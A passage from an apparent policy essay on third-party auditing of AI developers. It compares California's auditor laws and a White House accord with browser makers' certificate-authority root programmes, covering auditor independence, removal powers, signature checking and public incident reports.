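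Reputation may work less well for AI because auditors have few large clients. An accountancy firm with 500 clients of equal size loses 0.2% of its income if one leaves. An AI auditor that works only for the accord's six signatories would lose about 17%. California's ban on payment by result does not remove this pressure, since an auditor can lose next year's contract after a critical report even if it receives this year's fee in full.

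Some experimental evidence supports a different arrangement. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much the method of payment mattered.

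AI companies could pay into a similar fund, with an independent body choosing the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The history of web certificates suggests that a company can safely pay for its own audits as long as someone else can reject the auditor. CAs paid for theirs throughout, but Mozilla was still able to refuse audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after the WoSign affair.

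### How these bodies compare with root programmes

The table compares the browser makers' root programmes with California's two systems and the White House accord.

| | Browser root programmes | California's register (AB 1405) | California's IVOs (SB 813) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rules | Audit against published rules, then the browser maker's own judgement | Fee and information about the auditor; no competence check required | Demonstrated expertise; criteria due by 2028 | None specified |
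| Public incident reports | Expected from CAs, with public questioning | People can report misconduct to the agency, which need not publish the reports | None required | None specified |
| Power to remove | Yes, at once or in phases | Yes, after notice and a chance to correct or contest | Yes, under procedures due by 2028 | None specified |
| Penalties for false statements | Loss of browsers' trust | Removal and referral to the Attorney General | Possible loss of IVO status | None specified |
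| Public record of results | Certificates appear in public logs | Auditors' details only | Not required | None specified |

California's power to remove auditors resembles a browser maker's power to distrust a CA, but it would work more slowly and less automatically. When Chrome stops trusting a CA, users' browsers reject the CA's new certificates even if the users never hear of the decision. If California removed Corvane from the register, Corvane could no longer legally sell covered audits, but the hospital's software would keep accepting its signatures. The law also does not settle whether customers should still rely on reports Corvane signed before its removal.

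Every auditor will get a unique registration number and must show it in advertisements, but the law does not require audit reports to include it. The agency does not have to publish auditors' public keys either, so an impostor could copy a genuine number onto a forged report. If each entry in the register included the auditor's current key and the dates when the registration was valid, the hospital's software could check a report's signature directly against that key.

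The lack of public incident reports will probably matter more. Outsiders could not have exposed so much about WoSign and Symantec without such reports. A customer who reports an auditor in California may never learn whether others reported the same thing. Illinois's publication rules could give outsiders something to examine, depending on how much of each audit developers must disclose.

Removing an AI auditor could also leave its clients without another auditor to hire. Symantec's customers could buy certificates from DigiCert or dozens of other CAs, and the switch still took 21 months. If only three or four firms can audit the largest AI developers, California may hesitate to remove any of them, especially when a developer needs an annual audit to comply with Illinois law.
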